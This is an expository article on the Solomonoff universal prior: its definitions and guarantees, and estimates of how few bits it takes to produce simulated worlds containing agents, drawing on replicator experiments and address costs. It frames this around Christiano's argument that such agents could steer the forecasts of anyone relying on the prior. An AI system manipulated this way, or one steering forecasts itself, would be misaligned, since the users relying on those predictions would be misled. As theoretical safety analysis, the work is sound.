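# The universal prior and the agents that simple programs contain

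## What the universal prior is and what it guarantees

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of 0s and 1s that favours strings which short computer programs can print. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general starting point for prediction. It gives every computable hypothesis some weight before any data come in, and the weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes the hypothesis. As data arrive, the weights change according to the ordinary rules of probability. This method of forecasting is called Solomonoff induction, and the prior itself is often called the Solomonoff prior or the universal distribution.

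No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so it serves mainly as an ideal for comparing real methods, though it also has a more speculative use. Some very short programs, if they run for long enough, may produce whole worlds containing agents, meaning systems that have preferences and act to satisfy them. The prior gives these programs considerable weight because they are short. In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that such agents could come to steer the forecasts of anyone who relied on the prior. Whether they could depends on how many bits it takes to specify various things, and therefore on the exact definition of the prior.

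### Two definitions

Anyone who learns from data has to start with some preference among hypotheses. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this with a puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. What does it map 0 to? Of the 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit these observations, exactly 19<sup>15</sup> give each possible answer, so the data alone don't favor any answer. Most people still guess 0, because "leave the number alone" is a simple rule. Solomonoff's idea was to make this preference for simple rules exact by defining simplicity in terms of programs.

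His best-known definition goes through a computer fed with noise. Fix a universal machine, meaning an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. In the version that suits prediction, the *monotone* machine, the program comes in on a one-way tape and the output goes out on another, so the machine can never take back a bit once it has printed it. Now toss a fair coin for each bit of the input tape. Most of the resulting programs are rubbish, but some print things, and the universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

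$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and the asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which the machine has just finished reading when it prints the last bit of $x$. This avoids counting padded copies of the same program. A particular five-bit program has probability 1/32, and a particular six-bit program has probability 1/64.

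Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reach the same formula by counting. They treat all programs of some very large length $L$ as equally likely. If a short program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ produces its output and ignores the rest of the tape, exactly $2^{L-\ell(p)}$ of those programs begin with $p$. Its share of the total is therefore $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which favors short programs without a separate assumption that they are more likely.

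The second definition does put one in, and for that it needs a measure of simplicity. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov supplied the standard one. The *description length* of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than itself, whereas a one-line loop prints a thousand 9s. The same measure applies to hypotheses. A hypothesis $\nu$, in this setting, is a rule that assigns a probability $\nu(x)$ to each string $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. The universal prior is then an average over all such rules, with weights that fall off as their descriptions get longer:

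$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The sum includes every computable hypothesis. For technical reasons, it also includes some hypotheses whose probabilities a computer can only approach from below, and some that leave a little probability for the string stopping. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, developed this version. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, credits Levin with making the whole approach rigorous around 1970, since Solomonoff's own presentation had gaps.

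The two definitions look like different proposals. One runs deterministic programs on noise, the other averages over probabilistic theories. A short proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, connects them. Every program that gets a universal machine to print anything consists of a header, which tells $U$ which machine $T_i$ to imitate, followed by an input for that machine. If the header is $h_i$ bits long, it contributes a factor of $2^{-h_i}$ to the program's probability, and the input contributes the rest. Collect the terms of the first formula by header and it becomes

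$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-h_i}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the chance that $T_i$, running on coin flips of its own, prints a string that starts with $x$. (A chance event in the simulated process uses up some of those coin flips, which is how a deterministic machine can stand in for a probabilistic theory.) Each $\lambda_i$ is one of the hypotheses in Levin's class, and every hypothesis in the class is some $\lambda_i$. So $M$ already is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, with the header lengths in place of $K$.

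The change of weights changes the probability of any string by at most a constant factor. $M$ belongs to the class that $\xi$ averages over, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(M)}$ times $M(x)$ for every $x$. Likewise, $\xi$ is one of the hypotheses in $M$, so $M(x)$ is always at least a fixed fraction of $\xi(x)$. Wood and his co-authors also prove the stronger result that every mixture of this kind is exactly the coin-flip prior of some universal machine.

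Priors that agree about strings can still give different weights to hypotheses. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, gives an example with three hypotheses, where the first is a fifty-fifty blend of the other two. Putting a third of the weight on each gives exactly the same forecasts as putting half on each of the last two. So there is no single weight that the prior gives to a *theory*, whereas each program $p$ has a definite weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Claims about who or what controls a share of the prior therefore make most sense as claims about programs.

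### How much depends on the machine

Both definitions start from some chosen universal machine, and another choice gives other lengths. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Some program makes $U$ imitate $V$, and if that interpreter is $c$ bits long, then anything written for $V$ also runs on $U$ at an extra cost of $c$ bits:

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every string } x$$

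The constant depends on the two machines and not on the string.

The theorem gives no figure for the size of this constant. Rathmanner and Hutter rely on the "short compiler assumption", that a short interpreter always exists between any two "natural" systems. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that for any string, however complicated, someone could build a machine with the string wired into it, so that its description length on that machine is a single bit. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language, and that on strings of any fixed finite length, Solomonoff's prior can take any shape if one chooses the right machine.

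A constant that is small compared with a long file of data can still change probabilities enormously. If translating between two machines takes a one-kilobyte interpreter, which is 8,192 bits long, the machines may disagree about a string's probability by a factor of up to 2<sup>8192</sup>. This hardly matters to someone with gigabytes of data to predict, but it could matter a great deal to an argument that depends on whether one hypothesis is fifty bits shorter than another. People usually assume a machine that resembles an ordinary programming language, which does not follow from the theorem.

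### Bits as odds

To forecast with the prior, one conditions on what has already happened. If $x$ is the string so far, the probability that $y$ comes next is

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

In terms of programs, this means discarding every program whose output conflicts with $x$, keeping the relative weights of the rest, and looking at what they print next.

Take two programs that both print exactly the thousand bits seen so far, program A with a length of 300 bits and program B with a length of 310. Both fit the data perfectly, so the data leave the ratio of their weights alone, and the posterior odds are

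$$\frac{2^{-300}}{2^{-310}} = 2^{10} = 1024$$

to one in favour of A. Suppose that no other programs were left, and that A went on with a 1 where B went on with a 0. The forecast would then be a 1 with probability 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent. Should a 0 turn up after all, A is out and B takes everything.

In general, a lead of $n$ bits means odds of $2^n$ to one. Twenty bits is about a million to one, and a hundred bits is about 10<sup>30</sup> to one. Evidence can be measured in bits too. Suppose a third program, C, is only 290 bits long and treats each observation as the toss of a fair coin. C starts with a ten-bit lead over A, or 1,024 to one, but it gives each bit that occurs a probability of only one half, so it loses one bit relative to A at every step. After ten observations A and C are level, and after the full thousand C is 990 bits behind.

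Numbers count as well: if 1,024 different programs of 310 bits each printed what B prints, together they would weigh as much as A. As a rule the shortest programs still make up most of the sum. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, puts $M(x)$ at roughly $2^{-K(x)}$ for this reason, though he warns that the two formulas do not always make equally good forecasters. (Marcus Hutter also built a model of an ideal agent, AIXI, by joining Solomonoff's prior to decision theory.)

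### The guarantee

What recommends the prior to its admirers is a theorem that takes only a few lines to prove. Since $\xi$ is a sum of terms none of which is negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every hypothesis } \nu \text{ and every string } x$$

This property is *dominance*, and $M$ has it too, up to a constant factor.

To get from there to forecasts, score each forecast by its *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit. A forecast of 1/1024 for the event that occurs costs 10 bits, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Because the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the losses over $n$ steps add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ bits. Let $\mu$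 be the true source of the data, take logarithms of the dominance inequality, and the result is

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \;-\; \bigl(-\log_2 \mu(x_{1:n})\bigr) \;\le\; K(\mu)$$

The left side is the total loss of the universal mixture minus the total loss of a forecaster who knew the true source from the start. This excess is at most $K(\mu)$ bits for a sequence of any length. (For $M$ the bound is the same plus a constant.) The average excess over $n$ forecasts is therefore at most $K(\mu)/n$ bits per forecast. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) accordingly treats extrapolation as solved for anyone with unlimited computing time, once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it.

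If the source is deterministic, $\mu$ gives probability 1 to everything that happens and loses nothing, so $K(\mu)$ bounds the mixture's entire loss. Each time the mixture gives the actual next bit less than even odds, it loses more than one bit. That can therefore happen fewer than $K(\mu)$ times, ever. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 errors for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. For sources with real randomness in them, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared gaps between $M$'s probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected total:

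$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$ and $O(1)$ is a constant. An endless series of squares can have a finite total only if its terms shrink towards zero, so with probability 1 the forecasts converge to the truth.

Sterkenburg separates two ways to read such results. On the first, $M$ is reliable if a computable process generates the data, though one may doubt whether natural processes are computable. On the second, $\mu$ is any computable forecasting method to compare with $M$, and it need not be the source of the data. The log-loss inequality holds on every string, whatever produced it, so $M$ does at most $K(\mu)$ bits worse than $\mu$. Rathmanner and Hutter use a result of this second type for a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number.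 Simple computable methods can learn the bias from the tosses, so $M$ can too.

Both readings concern the total loss and leave open when the losses occur. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the inequality allows the mixture to give the true outcome a probability of 1/1024 on a hundred occasions, and those could be the occasions that somebody cared about most. Much less can be guaranteed about single steps in general, but Rathmanner and Hutter report one case. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability that $M$ gives to a 0 is about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This is because programs of the form "print $n$ ones and then a 0" fit the data up to step $n$, and the only extra length they need is a description of $n$. Round numbers have short descriptions, so $M$ gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny.

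The value of the guarantee also depends on how large $K(\mu)$ is relative to the amount of data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a complicated image, with a description length of a million bits, that appears repeatedly. The total bound allows about a million errors. But once the image has appeared, the forecaster has it, and a second theorem bounds the expected future error in terms of $K(\mu \mid x)$, the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the data $x$. In this example that number is close to zero. $K(\mu \mid x)$ stays large, and the guarantee is weak, when the future differs from the past in a complicated way that could not be predicted from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues worry about the same constants when the universal prior is compared with a specialised method that uses background knowledge. They propose giving the universal machine access to that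 knowledge too, and counting only the bits that a hypothesis adds to it.

Researchers disagree about whether theorems like these justify a preference for short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, while Sterkenburg criticizes the claim that Solomonoff's approach gives Occam's razor a foundation. The arguments about agents do not depend on who is right, because they start from the weights and would apply to anyone who used them, for whatever reason.

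### What the prior leaves out

No algorithm computes the universal prior, and any forecaster with the guarantee above has to be uncomputable. Sterkenburg traces this obstacle to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose that some computable forecasting method did as well, up to a constant, as every other computable method. We could then build a sequence by calculating the method's forecast at each step and choosing as the next bit a value to which it gave a probability of one half or less. Since the method is computable, so is the sequence, and some other computable method predicts it perfectly. The first method loses at least one bit at every step, so its loss relative to the second grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption.

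One can still approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total when a program $p$ prints a string that begins with $x$. The total converges to $M(x)$, but in general nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$.

The formula for $M$ weights a program by its length, regardless of its running time. A program that prints its first bit at once and one that first runs for 10<sup>100</sup> steps get the same weight if they are equally long. Some other priors, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, do penalize running time. Under Solomonoff's prior, a short program can compute an immense history just to print a few bits from somewhere in the middle of it, without losing any weight.

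The prior's hypotheses are rules for producing a string, not descriptions of a world. When you use the prior to forecast what you will see, the string is the record of your own observations. The cryptographer Wei Dai, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), asks how the method could apply to human perceptions, since they do not arrive as symbols. That difficulty mostly goes away for a camera wired to a computer, but a program that perfectly simulated the laws of physics and printed the state of the whole universe still would not predict what the camera records. As Lang explains, a hypothesis has to simulate your precise observations, so it must specify where and when in the universe you are. The bits that specify this count towards the hypothesis's length.

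A program's weight doesn't depend on how it produces its output either. One program might simulate the physics of the actual world and output what the actual camera records, while another might simulate a different world whose inhabitants happen to type the same string of bits. If both outputs match the data, the odds between the two programs depend only on the difference in their lengths.

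## How few bits it takes to produce a world with agents

A program that simulates another world and its inhabitants carries much weight in the prior only if it is short. Such a program can be short even though a full description of a mind would take a great many bits, because a program can produce things that nobody wrote into it.

### Spelling an agent out and growing one

Suppose a full description of some agent takes a million bits. A program with the description written into it is about a million bits long, so its weight is about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, which we can ignore.

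Random coin tosses do no better. A particular pattern of $n$ bits starts at any given position with probability $2^{-n}$, so it takes about $2^n$ tosses to appear. The million-bit agent would take about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, and a very short program can print every finite string in turn, so in a sense that program already contains the agent. But picking out the agent requires specifying its position in the output, and specifying one position out of $2^n$ takes about $n$ bits, as many as describing the agent directly.

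A program can instead grow an agent by stating a few laws and a starting condition, then applying the laws repeatedly. If the laws are suitable, some structures begin to copy themselves. The copies vary, some last longer or multiply faster, and over an enormous number of steps evolution may build an agent, even though the program doesn't contain the agent's million-bit description. If the laws and the starting condition together take 200 bits, this program has 2<sup>999,800</sup> times the weight of the one that spells the agent out.

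One inequality covers both cases:

$$K(\text{agent}) \le K(\text{world}) + K(\text{place} \mid \text{world}) + c$$

The first term on the right is the length of the shortest program that runs the world. The second is the number of bits needed to point to the agent given the world, and $c$ is a constant. In the output that lists every string, pointing to the agent takes about a million bits, so this saves nothing. In a lawful world it may take far fewer, because the laws produce agents repeatedly or because the agents spread so widely that almost any pointer would land on one.

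Some laws leave events to chance, and then the random bits that the simulation uses count towards its length. Producing agents of *some* sort can still take few extra bits. If two runs in five lead to agents, the requirement adds $-\log_2 0.4$, or about 1.3 bits. If only one run in a trillion does, it adds about 40 bits. The number of extra bits grows only logarithmically as agents become rarer, and much of the case that agents take few bits to produce depends on this.

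### Two estimates of the price

Christiano estimated in 2016 that a handful of bits would be enough to specify a rich physical universe where life could arise. He expected Turing machines with only two to four states to produce such universes. A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of instructions. For each state and each symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With $n$ states and two symbols there are $(4n)^{2n}$ possible tables, or 4,096 for two states and about 4.3 billion for four. Specifying one table therefore takes 12 bits for two states and 32 bits for four. Christiano's estimate is a guess, and he gave no example of a machine that produces such a universe.

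Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, itemised the bits needed to produce one particular world, the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway devised this world, which is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

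| Item | Bytes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 | Length of a real program |
| Starting pattern in an 8×8 box | 8 | Guess |
| Rule for reading out a cell | 2 | Guess |
| Total | 16 | Xu's range is 10 to 1,000 |

Only the rules have a measured length. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the six-byte figure and adds that a friend with experience of these contests estimates its real information content at closer to four bytes. But a six-byte program relies mostly on operations built into its language, and a universal machine without that language would also need an interpreter. With the 96-byte version, the total would be 106 bytes.

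The starting pattern is the weakest part of the tally. A box of 64 cells has 2<sup>64</sup> fillings, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so eight bytes are enough to specify any one of them. The tally is right only if at least one filling leads to intelligent life. Xu, who says he is no expert, mentions that a pattern in the Game of Life needs at least ten live cells to grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant in which a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes alive. These examples show that small patterns can do a lot, but they are far from intelligence. For example, a pattern can grow forever by leaving an endless trail of identical debris.

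Instead of specifying a starting pattern, a short program could fill an unlimited grid with random-looking cells in which every finite pattern occurs somewhere. If any finite starting pattern leads to agents, the grid contains it, however large it is. This makes the figure of eight bytes more plausible than it first seems, provided that the agents can survive among the debris around them, which is an open question for the Game of Life.

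The third item is a rule for getting a string out of the world, such as "read this cell every so many steps", and the agents can exist without it. Xu allows two bytes for the rule, assuming that the cell is easy to specify and that the interval is one of the huge numbers with short descriptions.

Xu's tally for a world with agents ranges from 80 to 8,000 bits. An 80-bit program has 2<sup>7920</sup> times the weight of an 8,000-bit one. The tally makes it plausible that a world with agents takes far fewer bits to specify than a spelled-out agent, but the range is too wide to show whether such a world takes fewer bits than some other hypothesis of a few hundred bits.

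### Small rules with large consequences

Rule 110 is the best evidence that very simple laws can have complex consequences. It governs a row of cells, each black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three colours have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole law. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 could carry out any computation, and others later proved it.

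Proofs of this sort rely on translating a program into a starting row and later rows back into an answer, and an elaborate enough translation could do the computing by itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) closes this loophole for Rule 110 by writing out the whole translation, which takes only polynomial time and uses memory proportional to the size of the input.

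Rule 110 can therefore simulate the Game of Life, or a planet, from a suitable starting row. Specifying a world with agents this way may still take many bits, because the starting row has to contain the program to be simulated, and its bits count as much as those of the rule. For the total to be small, agents would have to arise from simple or random starting rows, and a proof that a rule is universal does not show whether they do.

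Universality also doesn't guarantee replication. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a grid world, with 29 possible states for each cell, in which a pattern could reproduce. The pattern used a description of itself twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as a text to copy into it. The pattern could also carry out any computation, and the two abilities came to seem linked. People believed that the Game of Life contained replicators before anyone had proved it, because they knew the game was universal.

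Cotler and colleagues prove that this inference fails in general. They construct a world in which small computing heads travel along a row of cells. Each head marks every cell it leaves with an arrow showing which way it went. A head stops permanently if it comes near another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, but the heads can't pass information to each other, and no active pattern can keep producing working copies of itself. It is unknown whether Rule 110 supports replicators.

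This is less of an obstacle for the universal prior than it may seem, because a single head in that world could still simulate the Game of Life on its own stretch of cells, and any replicators in the game would appear in the simulation. But the starting cells would have to encode the simulation, which takes extra bits that a world where replicators appear unaided doesn't need.

### Replicators from random code

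Several groups have tried to find out how often that happens. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 2<sup>17</sup> programs of 64 random bytes each. The language, BFF, is a modified version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and make loops.

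In each round, or epoch, the experimenters paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte tape, ran it, then cut it in half and put the halves back in the soup. Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The experimenters did not reward any behavior. To detect when one program had taken over, they compressed the soup, since thousands of copies of one program compress far better than noise.

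Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In runs of only 128 epochs they did so 3 times in 1,000, so a lucky initial set of programs could not explain most takeovers. The share rose to about 50 per cent in runs with no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

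Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected takeovers, but a replicator may appear many times before one spreads. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore tested programs directly. They ran a candidate next to random noise, put the result next to fresh noise and repeated this for five generations in several parallel lines. A program passed if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survived. By this test, the soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for drawing 64 random bytes repeatedly with no interaction.

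Interaction therefore gave an advantage of only about six to one, and small changes to how the programs were drawn at random more than eliminated it. When Knierim and colleagues made each byte an instruction with probability one half, the average fell to 450,000 programs. When they also added the number 64 to the favoured bytes, the average fell to 94,000, so random sampling finds replicators quickly in this language. The 64 helps because two heads that are 64 positions apart start at matching places in the two programs, which makes an exact copy easier.

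Avida, an older platform whose programs are strings over an alphabet of 26 instructions, gives similar figures. Its usual ancestor is a hand-written replicator with 15 instructions. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) estimates that a thousand processors, each testing a million sequences a second, would need about 50,000 years to find a replicator of that length if this were the only one. But *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) tested a billion random sequences of that length and found 58 that replicated. Every sequence of nine instructions has been tested, and *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) analyses all 36,171 replicators among the 5.43 × 10<sup>12</sup> sequences. No sequence shorter than eight instructions replicates.

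Since a chance of one in $2^k$ is worth $k$ bits, we can compare these results with the cost of spelling out a single string:

| System | Replicators found | Bits to hit any replicator | Bits to spell out one string |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFF, 64 bytes | 1 in 2.9 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 25 | 512 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 58 in 10<sup>9</sup> | 24 | 71 |
| Avida, 9 instructions | 36,171 in 5.43 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 27 | 42 |

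Most of the bits in a typical replicator don't affect whether it replicates, and many different strings can replicate. An estimate of how many bits it takes to produce a world with life should therefore depend on how common replicators are rather than on the length of any one of them.

But whether replicators arise from random code depends heavily on the language. Avida has a built-in copy instruction. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ, by contrast, has only one instruction, which subtracts and then may jump. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in a variant. Neither version produced a replicator from random code, even after billions of executions.

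That failure matters less for the universal prior than for a laboratory. Even if all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, specifying the replicator would take no more than 200 bits. Nobody can search through 2<sup>200</sup> programs, but the prior weights a program by its length, however hard it is to find.

### From a replicator to an agent

A self-copying loop of bytes has no preferences and does not choose actions by their likely results. None of these soups has produced anything that does, so the step from replicator to agent has the least experimental support of any part of the argument.

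Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied a small part of that step in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled 32 grids with a total of 2<sup>19</sup> random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an old 8-bit microprocessor, and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to compute. A program that gave the right answers for three test inputs had a much better chance of interacting with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

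The early replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they wiped out programs that could do arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell. More compact copiers later displaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and solutions to harder polynomials accumulated in the remaining space. In grids with no exchange of programs, populations solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials, whereas moderate exchange let solutions to easy tasks turn into solutions to harder ones.

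In a minority of runs, Cicala and colleagues also found 32-byte programs that sensed their situation and acted on it in a very simple way. When the tests penalised running time, some programs evolved to check a register that usually held a non-zero value in a test and always held zero in an interaction, and to stop early in tests.

However, the arithmetic evolved because the experimenters rewarded it. The compact copiers took over even without tasks, though more slowly. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) also took replicators from random searches in Avida and tested whether they could gain new abilities in an environment that favours nine logic operations. In a world that grows from bare laws, nobody gives such rewards, so the pressure towards intelligence would have to come from the surroundings, including other replicators. Xu expects this pressure, reasoning that evolution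 is a simple mathematical regularity likely to appear in many universes. Evolution did lead to agents on Earth, but that is only one case.

### Which agents should be common late in a long run

If agents do appear, the late stages of their world matter most, because the universal prior doesn't penalize programs for running longer. Christiano and Xu both expect agents to control more and more of the world by then. This is partly due to selection, since groups that die out or stay small occupy little of a late world. The other reason is *instrumental convergence*, which means that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same means useful. More territory, energy and computing power would help with almost any goal.

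Suppose a million civilisations arise on a flat grid, and all but one stay within 1,000 cells each. The exception spreads in every direction at one cell per hundred steps. After a billion steps it covers a disc ten million cells in radius, which contains about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> cells, while all the others together hold 10<sup>9</sup>. The odds that a random inhabited cell belongs to the expanding civilisation are then about 300,000 to one. This result does not depend on what that civilisation wants, as long as it keeps expanding and nothing stops it.

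The soup experiments support some of this. In a well-mixed soup of $n$ programs, a successful replicator typically takes over at least half in about $\log n$ steps. On a square grid, where programs meet only their neighbours, the time grows with the side length, $\sqrt{n}$. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one working replicator in a random soup, a takeover followed within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time. If the replicator is the right-hand program in its first pairing, the other program's code can destroy it. When Knierim and colleagues limited how programs could assemble longer strings from copied pieces, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

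Expansion also favours robustness more clearly than cleverness. In an early system called Coreworld, simple two-instruction replicators often took over, while a more complex one that the experimenters had planted died out from its own copying errors. In the Z80 soups, the copiers that best withstood mutation won. Several Forth replicators were still competing on a grid after 20,000 steps, so a takeover need not leave a single winner.

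The selection argument gives good reason to think that, *among agents*, the expanding ones will hold most of a world late in its history. Concluding that agents will hold most of it at all requires assuming that foresight eventually outcompetes mindless copying on a large scale, since bacteria have survived and expanded on Earth for billions of years without anything like a plan. Christiano's own version is conditional on the universe being hospitable to expansion.

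### How far the estimates can be trusted

Some people doubt the whole approach because general intelligence may not be simple. No computer can run AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and any practical approximation might need a long program. The human brain certainly doesn't look like a short one. But the prior doesn't have to describe an agent directly. By the inequality above, an agent that grows in a simple world has a description no longer than that of the world plus a pointer to the agent. That pointer could still be long, because evolution may produce intelligence so rarely that even a huge world holds few agents, and locating one would then take many bits.

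Suitable laws may also be rare, but the number of bits needed to specify one grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If life required one physical constant to have the right value to a hundred decimal places, and those digits had no shorter description, specifying them would take about 332 bits, or 42 bytes, which is well within Xu's range. But nobody has surveyed simple laws in general. People designed BFF, Forth and the Z80 for computing, with convenient ways to copy data, so they are not a random sample of short programs. SUBLEQ and the world of isolated heads show that replicators can be unlikely to arise even under a universal rule.

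Our own universe is the only world in which we have seen agents, and we can't get the number of bits from it either. Physicists can write many of its laws in a small space, but they don't have a complete theory, so nobody knows how long a program for the universe would be, or whether one exists. There is also a selection effect, because observers can only find themselves in worlds that contain observers. The presence of agents here is therefore little evidence of how common they are elsewhere. If only one set of simple laws in 2<sup>1000</sup> led to agents, it would take a thousand more bits to pick out that set, and the people living under those laws would still see a world with agents in it.

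## What it costs to pick out one agent or one sensor

Suppose a program perfectly simulates our universe, including a weather station in Norway. To predict the readings of the station's thermometer, the program must also find the thermometer and convert its state into 0s and 1s. The instructions for doing this may take more bits than the instructions for simulating the universe.

### The two parts of a program

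A program of this kind has two parts. The first contains the laws and starting state of a world. The second, the *extraction rule*, reads one stream of bits out of that world. As with the agents in the previous section, the total length is roughly

$$K(\text{world}) + K(\text{rule} \mid \text{world})$$

If the world is the actual one and the rule reads the sensor you want to forecast, the program is the *intended model*.

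The American programmer Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that programs with these two parts contribute most of the weight of observers like us, because both parts can be short compared with a program that has the observer written into it. Nobody has proved this, and some other kind of program might be shorter still. The two parts also need not be separate, since an extraction rule could reuse the code for the laws as an address. The formula allows for this reuse, because its second term includes only the bits that the rule needs once the world is known. But the formula doesn't apply if the shortest program for someone's observations simulates no world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it easier to believe that the machine simulates a world than that the program divides neatly in two.

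### Why a universe can be cheaper than a room

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares several ways to predict what a particular woman will type next, including simulating her and her surroundings, simulating the Earth, and simulating the universe from its beginning. The first requires the least computing, but the prior penalizes only the length of the program, and describing a room in detail takes a long one. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections between its cells, so even one bit for each would take 10<sup>14</sup> bits. The program would also have to supply whatever enters the room from outside, such as phone calls and daylight. A simulation of the universe produces the woman, the room and the phone calls from laws and a starting state that may be far simpler.

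Chance complicates the comparison because the program has to specify every random outcome that shows up in the record, such as the result of a coin toss that the woman typed out. Outcomes that leave no trace in the record add no bits overall, because programs that differ only in those outcomes print the same string and their weights add up. The accidents that produced this species and this language might still take a great many bits to specify, but any program that predicts the same record has to account for them, so they may make little difference to the odds between two such programs.

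The universe has an advantage, but it needs a more complicated extraction rule. A simulation of one room already has the woman at its centre, whereas in a simulation of the universe the rule has to locate her. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so a fixed position in space won't work for long, and the rule has to follow her or her keyboard. It also has to define a keystroke in terms of whatever the laws describe, which might be particles or fields. Xu expects "pick out the typing" to be a very complicated procedure for this reason.

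A digital sensor is easier to pick out. If a camera sends its image down a single wire, the pixels are already in order, and the rule only has to find the wire and treat a high voltage as a 1. Otherwise the rule might also have to specify the order, which could take many bits. An arbitrary ordering of a million nerve fibres takes about 18 million bits, more than any of the previous section's estimates for a simple world.

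The simplest rules read, for example, one cell of a grid or the state of one particle. Their output looks nothing like a person's experience or a camera's recording, so the data rule them out immediately. Carlsmith wonders why, if simplicity decides what we are, we are not quarks. One answer is that every theory about which observer you are assumes that you are an observer. Even so, the intended model still needs a complicated rule, and the length of that rule counts against it.

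### What an address costs

If there are $N$ places and a program picks one of them with no place favoured over another, the choice takes $\log_2 N$ bits. There are perhaps 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the observable universe, so choosing one takes

$$\log_2 10^{22} = 22 \times 3.32 \approx 73 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation gives the cost of finding a particular square metre of the Earth at a particular second:

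| Choice | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 10<sup>22</sup> | 73 |
| Planet | 8 | 3 |
| Square metre of its surface | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 49 |
| Second since the Big Bang | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 58 |
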